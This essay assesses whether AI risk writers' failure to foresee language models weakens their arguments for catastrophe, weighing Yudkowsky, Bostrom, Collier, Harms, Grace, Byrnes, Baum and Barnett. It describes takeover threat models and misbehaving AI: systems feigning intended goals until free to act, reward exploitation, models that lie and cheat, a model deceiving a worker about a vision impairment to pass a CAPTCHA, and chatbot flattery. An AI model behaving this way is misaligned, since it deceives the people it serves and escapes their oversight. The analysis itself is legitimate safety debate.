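# Whether failing to foresee language models discredits AI risk arguments

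## What AI risk writers expected before language models

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are the best-known early writers to argue that an artificial intelligence more capable than humans could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. They did not expect companies to approach general AI by training large neural networks to predict text, as the leading companies have done. Critics treat that failure of foresight as a reason to distrust AI risk arguments, while defenders think it has little bearing on them.

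AI risk writers made both route forecasts, about how people would build advanced AI, and outcome forecasts, about what would happen once they had built it. Everyone agrees that the route forecasts were partly wrong. It is less clear how they were wrong, because both sides often rely on paraphrases of texts that are almost twenty years old.

### Language models, alignment and superintelligence

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. To make a language model, engineers feed the network passages of human writing and have it assign a probability to every possible next word (or token, which may be a piece of a word). The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. A probability of one half gives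 a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the engineers repeat this over an enormous body of text. Engineers don't enter rules of grammar or facts of geography by hand. Whatever the network learns about them is stored in the weights, and researchers can so far make sense of only fragments of those weights.

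A network at this stage continues text. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Turning it into an assistant takes a further stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the network's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the first network towards answers that the second rates highly. In the blog post *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj credits Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei with co-inventing the method. They meant it as a safety technique, but henryaj thinks it turned out to be essential for building dangerous AI. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. The language-model path consists of text prediction followed by these later stages.

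Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. Most of the difficulty comes from those untested situations. Developers can check behaviour in the cases they think of, but the risk writers worry about a case nobody can safely test, in which the AI could overpower the people checking it.

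### The machine Yudkowsky had in mind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He soon came to think that the project was more likely to kill everyone, and set out his reasons in essays and papers that date mostly from 2005 to 2008, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

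Before language models, AI risk writers argued roughly that a sufficiently capable AI would be better than humans at AI research and would use that ability to improve itself. Each version would be better at making improvements than the last, until a single system exceeded all of humanity in every mental ability. They called this the intelligence explosion, or "FOOM". The process would warp the programmers' intended values beyond recognition, and keeping humans alive would be unlikely to be the most efficient way to satisfy whatever values were left.

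Collier describes the systems in these early writings as hand-coded, each with its own architecture. Yudkowsky's statements from 2008 partly support her description. In a survey of AI as a global risk, he described Friendly AI, a machine built from the start to be safe, which would have to rewrite itself repeatedly while preserving its goal exactly. He thought neural networks were unsuited to this because the user cannot see how they reach their decisions. He thought the same of evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, because the resulting code does what the programmer asked only most of the time.

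He then described a nightmare scenario in which the field has mature, powerful and public techniques that combine to yield an unfriendly AI, but nobody can build a friendly one without redoing three decades of work. He was specifying a safe machine and warning about unsafe ones. He did not predict here that engineers would choose the transparent design, and he left open the possibility that opaque methods would produce powerful AI first.

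### His doubts about neural networks

Other writings of the period are less accommodating. The most cited is an essay on "logical" and "connectionist" AI ("connectionist" is the older name for the neural-network approach). MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a repost for discussion, dates the original to 17 November 2008 and summarizes its thesis as the claim that the two approaches are just two of many possible designs.

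Neural network enthusiasts argued that AI needed neural networks because logic-based programs had failed for decades to produce real intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the failure of one technique is no evidence for another, since there are far more than two to choose from. He remarked that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, but he drew no conclusion from that fact alone. He was more critical of logic-based programs, which he thought would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. He praised one neural network, a controller of about twenty neurons that let a legged robot learn to run in about a minute, because each neuron had its own name and equation and the builders knew how the network worked.

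Yudkowsky probably did not think large trained networks were likely to lead to general intelligence, since he repeatedly used them as an example of a stale idea. In the comments under the essay, he called himself "no fan of neurons". In other posts he mocked people who wire up a large network, point out that the brain is also large and interconnected, and wait for intelligence to emerge. In an earlier parable about people who want to build calculating machines without understanding arithmetic, one of the foolish proposals is to train a neural network to do sums without its makers ever knowing how it does them. Some of his defenders read the essay as making no prediction about neural networks, which is true of its logic but too generous about what he expected. Mainstream researchers, as Collier notes, did not think much of deep learning's prospects either.

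Yudkowsky has since conceded the point, and Collier gives him credit for it. The concessions are scattered and of different sizes:

- He has said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the best human players of Go, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains.
- In a 2021 exchange with Christiano he named people who had made bold and correct predictions. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had foreseen that deep learning would work at all. Amodei had foreseen that stacking more layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 (two early language models from OpenAI) where others expected the method to peter out.
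- In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman he treated his doubt that deep learning could go all the way to general intelligence as a prediction that had failed.

In the Fridman interview, Yudkowsky also said he had expected a series of separate discoveries, the last of which would produce something more clearly a general intelligence. He thought GPT-4 was probably GPT-3's architecture with about twenty times the computing power. He described it as on the threshold of general intelligence and hard to classify, which was "not quite how I expected it to play out".

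### From the village idiot to Einstein

The other forecast that critics bring up concerns pace. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, first published on 23 May 2008 (*[SEQ RERUN] My Childhood Role Model*), contains two diagrams of intelligence. The first shows the everyday scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other a little further along, and then continues far to the right. He reasoned that the two humans belong close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by some minor genetic tuning, whereas the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee is far larger. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the second diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far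 to the right.

Collier reports the claim that Yudkowsky predicted AIs would spend almost no time in the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, and that we have in fact had plenty of time there. This paraphrase is common, but the claim in Yudkowsky's essay is about the distance between the two "in the space of brain designs", and the essay contains no prediction of how long an AI would take to cover it.

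A short distance in the space of designs means a short time only if AI development moves through that space at a steady or quickening pace. Yudkowsky did believe something like this. An intelligence explosion quickens by definition, and in late 2008 he defended a fast version of it in a debate with Hanson, an economist who expected a much more gradual process. As late as 2021, he described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply. So Collier is probably right about his view, though she has attached it to a picture that does not express it.

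If AI systems have taken years to cross the range between the village idiot and Einstein, that is still some evidence against Yudkowsky's picture. Development may have been slower than the premise of accelerating progress implies, or the range may be wider than he drew it. A single scale may also be the wrong way to measure AI systems, because a system that outperforms most professionals at one task but makes mistakes on a simple one has no definite place between the idiot and Einstein.

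### Bostrom's list of routes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running it as software), biological enhancement of human minds, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations that link people. Language models fall under artificial intelligence, but so does nearly everything else a computer scientist might try. Because the list is so broad, it can hardly be wrong about language models, but it also deserves no credit for predicting them.

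### Three kinds of miss

The claim that AI risk writers failed to foresee language models can mean three different things, and the strength of the arguments on both sides depends on which one is true. Let L be the proposition that people come to approach general AI through language models.

*Silence* is the mildest miss: the forecaster never considered L, or never put a probability on it. *Low probability* means that the forecaster did consider L and thought it unlikely. This kind of miss has a size. On the logarithmic rule used above to score a language model, a forecaster who gave L 20% pays about 1.6 when it comes true, and one who gave it 5% pays about 3.0. The remaining kind is an *incompatible forecast*, where the forecaster asserted some other proposition Q that cannot be true together with L. Here the damage depends on confidence, because the probabilities of two incompatible propositions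 cannot add up to more than one:

P(L) ≤ 1 − P(Q)

Anyone who was 90% sure of Q gave L a probability of at most 10%, but a person who offered Q as a hunch, with 40% confidence, may have given L as much as 60%. That person need not have been surprised by L.

Bostrom's list omits language models, whereas Yudkowsky repeatedly disparaged neural networks. Some of his defenders argue that if he had foreseen what neural networks could do, he would have kept quiet to avoid speeding up a dangerous technology, but his public comments do not fit that explanation. A forecaster who wants to keep a prediction secret and still get credit for it can also publish a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that hides the text but can later be used to prove what it said, and nobody has produced such a hash.

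Yudkowsky's remarks on neural networks from 2007 and 2008 belong under low probability. They are too skeptical in tone to count as silence, and they are not a flat denial because the nightmare scenario has opaque techniques succeeding. The AlphaGo bet belongs here as well, though it involved money. Nobody can compute the size of the miss on L, since Yudkowsky attached no number to his doubts, and a critic could read the same remarks as 2% and a defender as 20%.

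Two of his expectations were incompatible with what happened. He assumed that the builders of a general AI would have to understand what they were building, but the engineers who train language models do not understand them in anything like the sense he meant. He also expected a distinct final discovery after which general intelligence would be obvious, and by his own account GPT-4 did not arrive that way. It is again hard to establish how confident he was, and the evidence for the second expectation is his own recollection fifteen years later. The village-idiot diagram conflicts with what happened only if one adds the premise about pace. In that case the error concerns the speed of progress, and it would have been an error whichever technical route AI had taken.

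The requirements for Friendly AI do not belong on a list of forecasts. Yudkowsky said that a safe machine could not be made of opaque networks, which is a claim about alignment. Companies have since built opaque networks, but that does not show whether he was right.

### The two claims

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think any of this affects their main conclusion. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, a supplement to their book, they answer no. Their worry is about future AI and long predates ChatGPT, and they call chatbots "a pit stop" on the way to the superintelligence that they say the companies are really after. Collier, who also takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously, finds this consistency suspicious. She writes that the architecture, the training methods and the requirements for progress have all turned out different from what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008,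 "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed".

Defenders say the risk arguments concern what a superintelligence would do, and hold however it is built. Critics say that people who misjudged so badly how AI would develop were reasoning unreliably, so their conclusions about the outcome deserve less trust.

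## The claim that the risk arguments do not depend on how AI is built

One defence of the AI risk arguments is path-independence, the claim that they hold whatever technical route leads to superintelligence. If it is true, the arguments never relied on a forecast about neural networks, so a wrong forecast cannot have damaged them. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome of building superintelligence, but Adler notes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they do not claim to know how it will come about, or whether it will take something beyond language models. They class that question as a "hard call", because small changes in the world could change the answer.

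The defence works only if the premises are true however AI is built, and if people have reasons to believe them that carry over from one method to another.

### The argument in five premises

Peter Wildeford, who reviewed the book, boiled its case down to eight numbered points. Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quotes them in full and thinks they lay out the case well. Harms works at MIRI and wrote his essay as a reply to Collier's review. Wildeford's last two points concern policy (a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, or at least the ability to pause later), and the one before them is the conclusion. The rest amounts to five premises:

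1. Superintelligence is possible, and people will keep trying to build it.
2. How intelligent an AI is does not settle what its goals are.
3. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
4. Nearly any goal makes power useful, because resources, self-preservation and the removal of threats help with almost anything.
5. If developers get the goals wrong in an AI that is able to take over the world, nobody can undo the mistake.

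Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that building superintelligence with current or foreseeable methods will cause human extinction. The premises as worded do not establish this, since an unreliable method may still work. Collier makes this objection in the comments under Harms's essay. She would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show in their book that nothing anyone now plans to do can succeed. That requires the much stronger premise that training almost never produces the intended goals.

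Three years before the book, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, assembled her own version of the argument from conversations with people who worry about AI risk. Its three steps are that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and that systems with such goals will then take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating resources. Grace lists gaps at every step. She thought the risk was a reasonable concern but did not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

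Wildeford includes her opening step in the premise about training, where he writes that AIs trained for general competence will develop goals of their own. It should be a separate premise, because an AI that doesn't pursue goals in a fairly strong sense has no use for power.

### Three machines to substitute

One way to test whether the risk arguments depend on how AI is built is to replace "superintelligence" with a particular kind of machine and see whether the reasons for each premise still apply. Three kinds of machine cover most of the dispute.

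One kind of AI is designed by hand, with programmers explicitly writing its goal and its methods of reasoning. Collier sees this kind in Yudkowsky's early essays. Another kind is a language model trained with both text prediction and reinforcement learning.

The last is a brain-like AI, which nobody has yet built. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, uses the term for a system that would share the algorithmic tricks that let human brains invent language, science and technology from scratch. It would learn a model of the world, use it to make plans, and learn from rewards which plans to prefer. Byrnes expects its safety problems to resemble those of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, more than those of a language model.

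### What survives the substitution

The reasons for thinking superintelligence is possible have little to do with how AI is built. One is that chess and Go programs overtook the best human players and then kept improving. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports the book's other reasons, including that no law of physics keeps silicon below the level of biological brains and that companies have strong profit motives to keep developing AI. The premise also requires only one approach to succeed, so the failure of any particular approach does not refute it.

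The evidence that people will pursue superintelligence also does not depend on how AI is built. According to *the simple case for ai catastrophe in four steps* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all named human-level or superhuman AI as their goal and have spent billions of dollars on it. They would presumably change methods if another method looked like a better way to reach that goal.

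Language models do affect how likely superintelligence looks and how soon it seems likely to arrive. Collier thinks the most compelling reason to expect extraordinarily capable AIs is that fairly capable ones exist and keep improving, and that evidence comes from only one way of building AI. Grace raises a separate doubt about how much room there is above human performance. Nobody can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, and an AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. She guesses that there is plenty of room in general. The amount of room depends on the tasks and would be the same for all three machines.

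The premise that intelligence does not determine goals still holds in a modest form. A programmer can give a hand-designed reasoner any goal that can be written down. A brain-like AI would also keep knowledge separate from desire, which Byrnes illustrates with an example. Suppose someone without any social instincts sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this doesn't make him want one, so he will join the queue only if he already did.

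In language models, competence and human-like behaviour develop together. A network learns to write as people do by learning to predict what they write, and human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride", as Byrnes puts it. Developers could still train the network towards something monstrous afterwards, which is enough for the modest premise. But Wildeford's wording, that an AI's intelligence is "independent" of its goals, suggests the stronger claim that knowing how an AI became capable tells us nothing about what it will want, which is false for language models.

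The premise about irreversible failure depends on the stakes. Harms compares the situation to a killer asteroid that astronomers have discovered late. Engineers have some spacecraft and a lot of relevant experience but only one attempt, because a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. An AI able to take over the world would put people in this position however they had built it. Harms and Collier disagree about whether gradual progress would give humanity more than one attempt.

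That is nearly true by definition, and it does not settle whether a superintelligence could take over. Collier objects that Harms assumes it could. She thinks AIs could exceed human experts in a wide range of abilities without being able to overthrow humanity, and that much would depend on how people and other AIs responded.

Grace doubts it for another reason. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge and institutions that other people built up over time. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. So we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society.

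In reply, Yudkowsky and Soares cite advantages that Kraus lists as speed of thought, larger memory and the ability to make copies within minutes. All three machines would have these advantages, because they come from digital hardware. The machines would differ in their access to accumulated knowledge, which Grace thinks is so important. A hand-designed AI would begin with what its programmers had supplied, while a language model has already read a large part of what humanity has written down. On this point, the route to AI that the risk writers failed to foresee looks more dangerous than the one they expected.

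### Goals and power

Whether power is useful to an AI depends on what it means for the AI to have a goal. Grace's clearest case is utility maximisation, in which a system always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes could satisfy them both, but each project might fail for lack of energy, so they will probably fight over it. Almost any maximiser whose goal can absorb more resources has a reason to take them from everybody else.

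A hand-designed maximiser fits this description by construction. The brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines more or less fits it too, since it acts on explicit plans that it prefers because of past and present rewards.

A language model trained only to predict text does not obviously fit the description of a maximiser. Grace describes systems that tend to bring about some result without seeking out every means to it. She imagines a household robot that runs entirely on reflexes, with instructions such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house well, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to pursue tidiness more consistently. In 2022 she guessed that the machine learning systems of the time were closer to this than to maximisers, but she acknowledged that people worry about later systems.

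Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI trained to succeed is thereby trained to want, in the mundane sense in which the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. Stockfish defends its queen because doing so helps it win. This argument works for reinforcement learning, which rewards success, but much less well for text prediction, which rewards a network for matching whatever people wrote, including accounts of failure and of losing interest. For language models, then, the strength of the premise depends on how companies train them, and it grows as developers add more training on outcomes.

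Grace has two further objections that apply equally to all three machines. First, some goals are short-term. A chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game has no reason to go off and gather resources for better chess. Second, taking over the world requires enormous effort. Grace would like some good romance and grants that ruling the universe might help, but the effort required makes the idea laughable. An AI might find a takeover much easier than she would, but the general argument doesn't settle whether it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals.

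### Training and intended goals

The premise about training changes most under substitution. All three machines might end up with the wrong goals, but for different reasons.

The fear about hand-designed AI was that its programmers would leave something out. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay that human value is fragile, meaning that omitting a single component could ruin everything. An AI whose programmers forgot about boredom might fill the future with one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that one could say the same of human faces, since a face without a nose is badly wrong. Yet image generators that have learned from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory does leave it out, and a person writing down human values from memory might well forget boredom. Grace suspects that people who accepted the conclusion in 2009 never revised it for machines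 that learn from examples.

If she is right, this reason for the premise applies to a hand-designed AI but not to a language model. Grace gives two other reasons why learned goals might be far from the intended ones. The first is that a finite set of examples never specifies a goal exactly, though more data reduces the error. The second, more serious reason is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act on its real one, which could be almost anything. Grace thinks that without this second problem the gap between learned and intended goals could be very small, perhaps no larger than the gap between two people's values.

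Yudkowsky and Soares draw another reason from evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. They conclude that selecting for good results can produce a mind that wants something else. The analogy applies to the other two kinds of AI, but not to a hand-designed AI, which nobody selects. Kraus points out a weakness in the analogy. AI companies can pause training, check on progress and introduce clever test cases, but no engineer could do this with evolution.

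Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how the risk depends on the way AI is built. He thinks a current language model does something clever mainly because a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. To illustrate, he makes up probabilities that a network will produce a correct version of a difficult mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after text prediction, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, text prediction contributes about 156 bits, feedback about 3 and reinforcement learning about 5. Imitation would account for some 95% of the total, a little under the 99% that Byrnes suggests. This measure somewhat overstates the role of imitation, because the last 5 bits, which come from selecting for success, turn a system that almost always fails into one that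 is sometimes useful.

Byrnes then sorts the behaviour of a model that has only learned to predict text into three groups. Some of it is nice and stays nice, some is nice until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Niceness on the internet is seldom the start of a ruthless scheme, so the sincere kind is far more common than the treacherous kind. Training on human feedback removes most of the incoherence but leaves the ratio of sincere to treacherous niceness unchanged, because the two look the same to the people giving feedback. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks selects for success by whatever means work, which Byrnes thinks shifts the ratio towards treachery. He supports this claim about reinforcement learning partly with a general argument and partly with reports from heavy users that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than earlier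 ones did. The diagram behind his account is a rough sketch, not based on measurements.

A brain-like AI would not start out by imitating human text. Its desires would come from a reward function, a piece of code that scores what happens, and nobody knows how to write one that makes kindness rewarding for its own sake. Programs that learn from reward functions are known to exploit them. One program playing Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Byrnes therefore expects a brain-like AI to be callous unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough first.

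Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, disagrees with Byrnes about brains. He thinks human values form in a fairly simple way, on principles not very different from those of deep learning, and he puts the chance of doom at around 5%. If he is right, the way humans form values offers some hope for brain-like machines too. But Pope and Byrnes both base their arguments on what they think a particular learning process produces.

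Byrnes is one of the gloomier writers on AI, but he says that the strength of his argument depends on how AI is built. He calls it bizarrely over-optimistic to put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) he still expects a ruthless superintelligence by default. Yet he counts the decent behaviour of current language models as real evidence in their favour. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says he disagrees with most of the field because other researchers expect language models to scale to superintelligence and he does not. He thinks those researchers should worry more as reinforcement learning takes over from imitation, so he does not consider the language-model route safe either.

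### Two senses of path-independence

People who call the risk arguments path-independent may mean that the conclusion does not mention how AI is built, or that the evidence for the premises does not come from a particular way of building it. The second claim does not follow from the first, and defenders need it if a surprise about how AI is built is to leave their confidence unchanged. For example, the premise "Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend" mentions no particular design, but the reasons for believing it have included forgetful programmers, unreadable weights and badly written reward functions, which depend on how the AI is built.

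Strictly speaking, the book's thesis isn't path-independent even in the first sense. The thesis, which Kraus quotes in full, covers only a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The restriction is sensible because it ties the prediction to what people do not yet know how to do. It also means that advances in technique or understanding could put a future project outside the thesis.

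A little probability shows why the second sense matters. Let D be the proposition that superintelligence, once built, leads to catastrophe, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the possible routes to it. Then

P(D) = P(r₁) × P(D | r₁) + P(r₂) × P(D | r₂) + …

If the chance of catastrophe is about the same on every route to AI, learning which route is taken barely changes the overall risk. Suppose instead that someone gives an 80% chance to hand-designed AI, with a 90% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance to language models, with a 40% risk. Their overall estimate of the risk is 80%. If they then learn that the route is language models, their estimate falls to 40%, although the wording of D hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and others could just as easily make the risk rise. Byrnes is pessimistic about humanity's prospects because he gives most of the probability to a route that he considers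 worse than language models.

Grace puts corporations into the argument in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals, nobody can give them exactly the right ones, and their abilities far exceed any individual's. Most of the reasoning still applies, yet few people think corporations will wipe out humanity. One can answer that corporations consist of human beings, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to be that dangerous. Grace accepts that these may be good answers, but then the argument about AI has to say that AI differs from corporations in these ways. If it used no facts about the machine, it would apply equally to corporations.

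### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

The second chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". The online *Resources for Chapter 2* describes modern AIs as "unlike traditional handcrafted software", and the book treats this as a reason to expect strange goals that nobody can control. Collier finds this argument odd. In 2006, she writes, Yudkowsky assumed that people would craft AIs, yet he reached the same conclusion because he expected the intelligence explosion to warp the AIs' values. If that is the real danger, it hardly matters how people made the earlier, weaker systems. She anticipates the reply that the essential dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on architecture, and asks why the book then spends so much time on it.

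Harms agrees with the reply ("Yes! Exactly!") and gives several reasons for including the discussion of architecture. The discussion shows that the authors understand modern AI, and it starts from systems like ChatGPT that general readers have heard of. It also shows how little researchers understand about what goes on inside AIs and describes the tools developers have for aligning them. He adds that this ignorance is a "massive" reason alignment is hard for the kinds of AI people build today, though not the only one.

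He also rejects Collier's history. As he remembers it, the argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them, and it was never that values would shift during self-improvement. The old texts support him on the main point. Grace, who has no stake in this dispute, also reads the 2009 essay on fragile value as a warning about writing values down wrongly, a mistake that would come before any self-improvement. But the worry Collier describes did exist. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI had to preserve its goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code, and Harms acknowledges that there was work on this problem.

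His reply refutes the suggestion that arguing from architecture is inconsistent. One can think both that programmers don't know how to write down good values and that engineers can't check which values training has produced. These arguments apply to two different ways of building AI, and they can consistently support the same conclusion. The explanations about what readers find familiar are reasonable for a popular book. The explanation about ignorance matters more, because in giving it he concedes that an important part of the case, for the machines people are actually building, depends on facts about how they build them.

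The remaining part of Collier's objection is about confidence. Nobody in 2006 could have based their certainty on the opacity of language models. When engineers stopped trying to write general AI by hand, the argument about hand-written values no longer applied, and an argument about training replaced it. Keeping the same confidence would be justified only if the new argument were exactly as strong as the old one.

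Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about the mechanism. Harms reports a recent conversation in which Yudkowsky explained why the book says little about fragile value. He thinks current technology is too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not freedom. He expects training to get some of the AI's goals roughly right in familiar situations, but he expects the outcomes it would most prefer in other situations to be very different from what its developers hoped for. That is a reason to be more pessimistic about grown AIs than about crafted ones.

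Collier points to contrary evidence that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which encodes human values and ways of thinking, and that their misbehaviour has so far been fairly comprehensible. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps users talking, which is good for business. Harms doubts that anyone knows the motives of "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, or that it was enough of an agent to have any. He may be right, but the point about human writing does not depend on Sydney. If unreadable weights count as evidence about language models, so does the human writing those weights were fitted to. Collier's complaint that the book uses evidence selectively is broader than this exchange.

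### An assessment for one route

A risk assessment can also start from a particular kind of machine. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took from earlier theoretical work a list of characteristics that an AI might need in order to take over the world, and then checked how far language models had them. Six concern ability: increasing its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and being economically productive. The seventh is having dangerous goals. He combined them in a simple model:

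R = P_T(C₁, …, C₆) × P_K(C₇)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and P_K is the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results. Baum gives no formula for P_T because nobody knows how the six abilities combine. He also warns that the list may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

The six abilities come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which predates modern language models, so the checklist really is independent of the route. Baum says the same method would work for any type of AI. The entries on the checklist are another matter, because he could fill them in only by looking at actual models:

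- On strategizing, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, and it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".
- On manipulation, a model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have a vision impairment.
- On hacking and research, models mostly served as tools for people and did not act for themselves.
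- On increasing their own intelligence, one group had models write a million programming problems with solutions and improved the models' coding by training on them, but the gain was confined to coding.

Baum concluded that the models of the time had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. He put the risk from later models above zero but declined to say how far above, because experts disagree about the limits of deep learning and the models had already produced surprises. His entries describe systems from 2024 or earlier, so they can't be used to judge the AI agents of late 2026. His finding also does not contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry about later systems. He recommends watching the same abilities for warning signs that the risk is changing.

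Baum's treatment of goals is less convincing. In one of his scenarios, a language model takes over the world and turns it into a giant factory for predicting the next token more accurately. This assumes that the model adopts the quantity it was trained on as its own goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not work that way, and on Byrnes's account a language model picks up human-like habits without acquiring prediction as a goal. Baum offers the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast, but it still applies an argument made for a hand-designed maximiser to a language model.

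## Whether language models' grasp of human values refutes a premise

Language models could still weaken the risk arguments directly, by contradicting a premise. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made the best-documented case that they do. He argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI had long thought it hard to tell a machine what people value, and that GPT-4 shows it is easier than they thought. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that this was never the difficulty they meant. Much of the dispute is about what they wrote between 2007 and 2017.

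### The mother in the burning building

Both sides refer to a parable from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) about the Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother inside. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

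He could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. He also cares whether she suffers burns or a terrible fright, and to some extent whether the family dog survives. Each condition he adds still leaves out other things he cares about. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and added that a finite description could capture all the judgements a person would make, but that it would not be short.

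GPT-4's answers reflect an understanding that people who ask for help with a burning building don't want an explosion. Critics often treat this alone as refuting the parable, but Barnett makes a more careful version of the argument.

### What Barnett claimed

Barnett separates what an AI understands from what its developers can specify. An AI understands human values if the knowledge is somewhere inside it, but this may not help anyone, because the AI could lie about what it knows or say nothing. Developers have a specification only if they have an explicit function, V(x), that they can use to rate any outcome x about as well as an ordinary person would. Getting an AI to care about V, meaning that it acts to bring about outcomes that score highly, is a further task.

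He thinks people at MIRI expected it to be hard to specify human values as well as to make an AI care about them, and he quotes a lot of evidence. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome). Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for a fictional AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cares about.

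GPT-4 usually does what its users mean, even when they word a request badly. It also gives sensible answers to moral questions, in text anyone can read. Barnett inferred that developers would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as V. He offered to bet that such models would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

He opens the essay by asking readers not to conclude that MIRI expected AIs to be ignorant of human values. Nor does he claim that GPT-4 cares about those values or that the specification problem is completely solved. His conclusion is that people at MIRI should probably think alignment somewhat easier than they did before. He even says that it matters much less whether their arguments were mistaken ten years earlier than whether their present ones are right. (He later co-wrote a more sweeping criticism,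 *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.)

### Predicting and preferring

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said he had always distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and that he had only worried about the preferences.

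Let H(x) be the rating that people would give to outcome x. An AI predicts human values if it can estimate H(x) accurately. It prefers what people value only if it also chooses its actions by that estimate. If the AI maximises a utility function U, estimating H accurately does not make U equal to H. An AI that wants paperclips and has a perfect estimate of H will know exactly how much people would hate its plan, and can use that knowledge to stop them from interfering. MIRI's technical agenda, in a passage that Barnett himself quotes, gives the example of people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not turn against contraception.

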